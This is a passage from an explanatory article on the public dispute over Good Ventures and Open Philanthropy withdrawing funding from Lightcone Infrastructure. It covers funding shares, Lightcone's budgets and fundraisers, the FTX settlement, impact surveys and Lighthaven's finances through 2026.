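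In the replies to Tremlett, the head of another organisation responded to the broad version of Habryka's claim with only "This is false". Others offered counterexamples, including three grants to the Niskanen Center, a think tank with libertarian roots, and a 2021 grant to a criminal justice programme at the American Conservative Union. Open Philanthropy had therefore funded some right-leaning groups in the past, but Habryka's claim was about what it would fund after the change. At least the 2021 grant predates the change, so it can't test that claim.

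### How much money came from elsewhere

Muehlhauser had stressed that his colleagues advised more than 20 other philanthropists. Habryka thought this understated the seriousness of losing Good Ventures' support, because Good Ventures supplied "95%+" of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced and would probably continue to. Muehlhauser said the figure was untrue, especially for his own AI governance and policy team. Habryka accepted that the share might be much lower for that team, but offered to bet that it was above 90 percent for Open Philanthropy as a whole in 2024.

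The bet depended on what counts as influence. Habryka argued that Open Philanthropy should get no credit for a grant that another donor would have made anyway. Muehlhauser declined to spend more time on the argument but linked to one joint project as a counterexample, and Habryka worked through it. He estimated that donors other than Good Ventures were putting in $20 million a year for four years. He gave Open Philanthropy half the credit, because other people had helped to organise the project and the donors' own interests had largely determined its subject. That left $10 million a year, against about $600 million from Good Ventures:

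- At half credit, the project makes up 10/610 of the total, or about 1.6 percent.
- At full credit, it makes up 20/620, or about 3.2 percent.
- For outside money to reach 5 percent, Open Philanthropy would need credit for about $32 million a year, or slightly more than three such projects at half credit.

Habryka did not think there were three projects of that size. The arithmetic is correct, but it is based on a single example. The many smaller grants that Muehlhauser's team had helped arrange would add to the total.

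Berger's annual letters allow a rough check. Other donors supplied 15 percent of the money in 2024, which leaves Good Ventures with 85 percent and supports Muehlhauser. If Open Philanthropy gets half the credit for the outside money, as Habryka proposed, Good Ventures' share rises to about 92 percent. Habryka would then have won his bet, but the credit would have to be cut to about 30 percent for the share to reach 95 percent. His forecast did worse, because other donors supplied roughly a fifth of the money in 2025, and Good Ventures' share was about 89 percent even at half credit.

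### The claim of net harm

Habryka's most sweeping claim was that the combined portfolio of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures was "quite bad for the world", especially after the cuts. He was confident that the vast majority of readers would disagree. One reader objected that Habryka had explained in his earlier comments why the portfolio could be better, but not why it did harm.

Habryka's remarks elsewhere contain parts of an argument. He thought that a large funder's refusal to support right-of-centre groups gave AI policy organisations a reason to avoid conservatives, which helped make AI safety a partisan issue. He also thought that money for rapid growth could damage a movement that lacked good places to argue and coordinate. Either effect would be a harm, not just a missed opportunity. But he did not estimate the size of the harm or weigh it against the good done by the rest of the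 portfolio, most of which had nothing to do with AI. He himself praised the work on lead poisoning, although he cared about it far less.

A LessWrong commenter was much less bothered by the withdrawal from rationalist projects but was also disappointed in Open Philanthropy. The commenter said Open Philanthropy had tried to hold back people who wanted to explain the dangers of AI plainly to policymakers, and that it had a poor reputation in many policy circles despite its caution. But the commenter also credited it with building the field and starting the careers of some of its leaders, and did not conclude that it had done more harm than good.

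Habryka was much less sure that Open Philanthropy did harm other than through the limits Good Ventures set. In 2025 he wrote that it would probably have been good for the world if Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, had stayed in charge. This shifts some of the blame from Moskovitz to the people who ran Open Philanthropy after Karnofsky.

Both men eventually left the EA Forum. Habryka, in *All of Habryka [Deactivated]'s Comments + Replies*, said he was deactivating his account because he saw little point in commenting further and thought it did at least a bit of harm.

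Habryka gave the fullest version of his complaint in the April 2025 podcast *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*. He said that a good project now had to be obviously unlikely to embarrass Good Ventures, because Open Philanthropy's staff did not have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. This fits Berger's higher bar for grants that might use up the funders' bandwidth, but it fits less well with what he wrote a few months before the June 2024 announcement, that Tuna and Moskovitz had become more involved and some decisions would now reflect their input. The two accounts are compatible if the extra contact was mainly with Berger and did not reach the staff who investigated grants.

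The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided and said that Habryka was unhappy about this too. They had invited Open Philanthropy to record its own episode. It declined but sent a written response, which they read out at the end. One listener took the responses as a sign that Open Philanthropy could not evaluate unusual projects and had come to select for whatever pleased its funders. Another called the episode a "self-indulgent whinge" and thought Habryka's manner might alone explain why neither organisation wanted to fund Lightcone.

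## What the withdrawal did to Lightcone

On 30 November 2024, five and a half months after Good Ventures' announcement, Habryka opened a public fundraiser for Lightcone with a LessWrong post, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. He asked for $3 million to cover the next twelve months. Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank. He wrote that it had gone from being an $8 million-a-year organisation to a $3 million one. In the comments he added that salaries had been at about half their normal level for six to eight months. He had given up his own pay, and had donated about $300,000 to Lightcone at the end of 2023.

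Much of this began before June 2024. Habryka dated the fall in spending to 2023, and the pay cuts must have started between about April and June 2024, when Good Ventures had only just made its decision or had not yet announced it. The $8 million may also not reflect Lightcone's usual costs. In an earlier budget, Habryka listed $10.5 million in spending for one year, including $6.25 million to renovate the campus, and warned that the year was not typical. Spending probably fell partly because the renovation ended.

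### Why Lightcone needed $3 million

When a reader asked where the money went, Habryka posted a projected budget:

| Item | Projected amount |
|---|---|
| Core staff (six people) | $1.4 million |
| Lighthaven upkeep, including its staff and property tax | $1.6 million |
| Interest on the Lighthaven mortgage | $1 million |
| Other software and accounting staff | $330,000 |
| Web hosting and software subscriptions | $120,000 |
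| **Total costs** | **$4.45 million** |
| Expected income from Lighthaven | $2.55 million |
| **Shortfall** | **$1.9 million** |

The budget did not include a postponed mortgage interest payment. Lightcone owed $1 million in interest every November, and it had postponed the 2024 payment until March 2025. It therefore had to pay twice within twelve months, which raised the amount it needed to $2.9 million. The one-off payment made up about a third of what Habryka asked for.

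Lightcone took on its mortgage when money was easier to get. It bought the Berkeley hotel that became Lighthaven for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million renovating it, with a $20 million loan from Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Habryka originally expected the campus to lose $1 million a year. In 2024 it took in about $1.8 million and cost $2.6 million, including interest. He forecast that it would break even in 2025.

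One donor gave $500 but did not give more, partly because they worried that financial trouble at Lighthaven would also bring down LessWrong. Habryka replied that this was backwards, because LessWrong and Lightcone's other unpaid work accounted for most of the ordinary shortfall. The donor then doubled the gift. But Lighthaven's costs also included the postponed interest. Another member of Lightcone's team estimated that, with this interest included, the campus would take just under half of that year's donations.

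### Three funders at once

Good Ventures was one of three large funders that had stopped or reduced their support for Lightcone. Another was the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable programme, which collapsed with FTX. FTX's bankruptcy estate then sued Lightcone to recover the money. Lightcone returned about half of what it had received and spent another 15 percent on legal fees. Habryka said the case took up most of his energy for a year.

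The settlement also reduced what Lightcone could get from SFF, the third funder. Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation provided the $1.7 million that Lightcone paid the estate, and treated part of it as an advance on later donations. Tallinn would pay only half of any future grant that SFF recommended for Lightcone until the withheld halves added up to $1.29 million. Lightcone was already at a disadvantage at SFF, because about half of SFF's recommenders were usually too close to Lightcone to take part in decisions about it.

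Habryka wrote that, "speaking extremely roughly", two thirds of Lightcone's funders had gone since 2022 and another sixth of its funding would go towards the FTX debt, leaving a sixth. This assumes that the three funders had each given about the same amount. On that assumption, Good Ventures' withdrawal accounts for the loss of a third of the old funding and FTX's collapse for the loss of half, since the collapse also led to the withholding at SFF.

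The grants that Open Philanthropy recommended give a better idea of what Lightcone lost from Good Ventures. Spread evenly over two years each, they come to:

- $2.25 million a year from the $4.5 million recommended in 2022, or 75 percent of the $3 million Lightcone now wanted.
- $1.48 million a year from the $2.96 million recommended in 2023, or about 49 percent.
- $1.3 million a year from the part of the 2023 money meant for LessWrong and new projects, or about 43 percent.

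Because the grants overlapped, Lightcone may have received more than any of these figures in some years. The last figure is the most relevant to the June 2024 decision because it leaves out the work that Open Philanthropy had already dropped. It would have covered about two thirds of the ordinary $1.9 million shortfall.

That assumes Open Philanthropy would have renewed its support at the same level. Eli Rose, a grantmaker there who had worked on several of Lightcone's grants, commented on Habryka's post that Good Ventures withdrew before his team had decided whether to keep funding Lightcone, or how much to give, and that he was not sure what they would have decided. Lightcone therefore lost a good chance of receiving more than $1 million a year, but the exact amount it would have received is unknown.

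### Who paid instead

Some of the largest replacement gifts came before Good Ventures announced its withdrawal in June 2024. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb each gave $1 million, and the blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000. Habryka credited these and other donors with helping Lightcone survive that year. Their money also made Lightcone less dependent on institutions.

The fundraiser relied much more on LessWrong's own users. It opened with a $150,000 donation, and Lightcone named part of its gardens after the donor in return. Commenters reported gifts ranging from $10 to $25,000. At first, anyone who gave $1,000 could have a bench with a plaque, but Lightcone ran short of benches and raised the price to $2,000.

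By 19 January 2025 Lightcone had raised over $2.1 million, about 70 percent of its goal, and Habryka expected another $100,000 to $200,000. He thought the shortfall would cause "some difficulties", but that Lightcone had passed the $2 million it probably needed to avoid closing or making very extensive cuts. In a few weeks, its supporters had given roughly as much as Open Philanthropy's larger set of grants had provided in a year, but those grants had given Lightcone two years of security, and it would have to ask its supporters again in twelve months.

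In mid-2025, Lightcone received more money from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to projects that support the effective altruism movement. The money let Lightcone pay the postponed interest without borrowing against a building it owned next to Lighthaven. Habryka had written in November 2024 that Lightcone had never applied to the Infrastructure Fund, because he helped run a sister fund and considered the conflict of interest too awkward. Lightcone presumably applied later. Habryka did not expect a second grant, because the fund was getting new leaders who he thought would be more worried about their reputation.

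Donations almost exactly covered Lightcone's net spending for 2025, which was about $3.1 million: $1.7 million for LessWrong and other projects, $400,000 for Lighthaven's losses and $1 million for the postponed interest.

### Had past funders lost confidence?

Habryka told prospective donors that none of Lightcone's past funders had come to think it less cost-effective. He argued that they had stopped or reduced their support for other reasons, which made Lightcone an unusually good opportunity for anyone still free to give. His best evidence came from two surveys by Open Philanthropy of people it thought were doing promising work on catastrophic risks.

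The 2020 survey had about 200 respondents, who reported what had helped them enter the field or made them more effective. Open Philanthropy gave more weight to respondents whose work it expected to matter most, and compared the results with what each organisation had spent. LessWrong cost $46 per "impact point", against $88 for the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and $273 for the Center for Applied Rationality. Only the summer camp SPARC cost less, at $9, not counting the value of its volunteers' time.

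In 2023 about 350 people answered a similar survey and picked the four influences that had mattered most to them. About 40 chose LessWrong, not counting the writing of its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and about 15 chose Lightcone's other work. About 125 chose 80,000 Hours, which had a much larger budget. Habryka divided these numbers by his estimates of what each organisation had spent, and got 6.8 mentions per million dollars for Lightcone and 6.4 for 80,000 Hours. He called this "an abuse of numbers". A small error in either estimate could reverse the order, so he can claim at most that Lightcone did about as well as the best of the others.

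Rose thought the method broadly made sense, but pointed out that it could hardly detect harm. Open Philanthropy had invited people who were already doing work it admired, so the method was unlikely to reach anyone LessWrong had put off. This is a serious gap in a dispute with Moskovitz, who worried about the people the community repelled.

The surveys are also too old to settle whether funders had changed their minds. Both came before Open Philanthropy stopped funding all of Lightcone's projects except LessWrong in 2023. That decision is the most obvious evidence against Habryka's claim, though it may have had nothing to do with cost-effectiveness.

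Rose's view supports Habryka's claim for LessWrong, but not for Lightcone as a whole. He thought the site and its sister forum for technical AI safety research had been strongly positive, and that readers who shared Lightcone's goals could reasonably consider it one of their best options. He had no strong view on Lightcone's other current projects, including Lighthaven.

### What an extra dollar would do

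An organisation can be very valuable and still have little use for a larger budget. Rose suspected this was partly true of LessWrong, because its users write most of its content. He guessed that the benefit of extra spending fell off perhaps three to ten times more steeply there than at many other grantees, though he called the number "very made-up".

A LessWrong user who called the site a clear success had a similar doubt, and worried that its developers were adding too many features. Habryka replied that an earlier version of LessWrong had declined once active development stopped, and that without development he would expect the current one to die slowly within three or four years. He also said that Lightcone could cut its spending by only about 20 percent, even if it dismissed its specialist software engineers and a third of its core staff, because two mortgage payments made up so much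 of the year's costs. The user became more optimistic about paying for development.

Another donor gave $3,000 out of a sense of fairness, having benefited from the site for years. But they thought that any money beyond the roughly $3 million Lightcone needed to avoid substantial downsizing would probably do more good elsewhere. Lightcone raised little more than that in 2025, so the objection applied to little of the money it received.

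Habryka could estimate Lighthaven's value from the prices it charged. Lightcone had asked many event organisers for the most they would be willing to pay, estimated its own extra cost of hosting them, and charged the midpoint. On average, organisers valued an event at about twice that extra cost. An event that cost an extra $100 to host was therefore worth $200 to the organiser, who paid $150, so its value was about 1.33 times the revenue. Applying that ratio to the $3.1 million that events brought in during 2025 gives about $4.1 million of value, compared with total Lighthaven costs of $3.6 million.

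The calculation assumes that the organisers who negotiated this way were typical. It also measures the venue's value to its customers, many of them charities, so it is of little use to a donor unless the customers' events are worth paying for. Habryka accepted that condition, but anyone who shares Moskovitz's objections to some of the people at Lighthaven would probably reject it.

Some supporters shared a milder form of his concern. A donor who had given $10,000 with his wife wondered whether politicians would take AI risk less seriously because they associated it with "nerdy weirdos", in which case LessWrong might have done more harm than good. He still considered Lightcone one of the best places to give.

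### Lightcone since the first fundraiser

Lightcone was close to running out of money again in December 2025. Habryka reported less than a month's reserves and asked for $3 million, though about $2 million would be enough to carry on as before. If donors did not give or pledge at least $1.4 million, he expected to close Lightcone and begin selling Lighthaven. He wrote that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) still seemed to have "some kind of blacklist" against recommending grants to Lightcone. Two months earlier, Berger had announced that Good Ventures would reconsider some of the areas it had left.

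SFF promised to add 12.5 percent to the first $2.6 million of donations. The rate would have been 25 percent without the FTX debt. Habryka said that a fully successful fundraiser would almost finish paying off that debt, so that Lightcone could soon receive its SFF grants in full.

Lightcone also had new work to show donors. It had built the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the near future of AI, and helped promote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Scott Alexander, who had helped write the scenario, mentioned these projects when he advertised the fundraiser in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 413*. Lightcone had done less to help donors find and share good grants, and Habryka blamed this largely on a lack of money for that work.

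Mikhail Samin, a critic of Habryka, advised against donating to Lightcone, partly because running LessWrong cost much less than Lightcone spent. The website did account for only somewhat over $1 million of a budget more than four times as large, but Lighthaven's customers paid for most of the rest. Samin also objected that Lighthaven served people who were developing dangerous AI. Like Moskovitz, he held the venue responsible for the people it hosted, though the two objected to different people.

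By August 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's donation page showed $1,458,355 from 69 supporters, just above the level at which Habryka had expected Lightcone to close. SFF's contribution would bring that to about $1.64 million. The page probably leaves out gifts made by other routes, so Lightcone may have reached the $2 million it wanted for normal operations. It stayed open and that year launched Lightcone Commons, its new grant process for other donors. Habryka had planned something like this partly because he expected employees of the AI company Anthropic to start giving away billions of dollars.

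Lighthaven came close to covering its costs in 2025. By Habryka's figures, it lost $400,000, including about $300,000 of property tax that Lightcone hoped to recover as a charity. An estimate from June 2026 put the loss at about $150,000, apparently without the tax, with revenue forecast to grow from $3.25 million to $3.5 million in 2026, enough to pay that year's interest. But MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that had supplied about $1.2 million of Lighthaven's 2025 revenue, was moving its summer programme to its own building, and as of June Lighthaven still had few bookings for the autumn.
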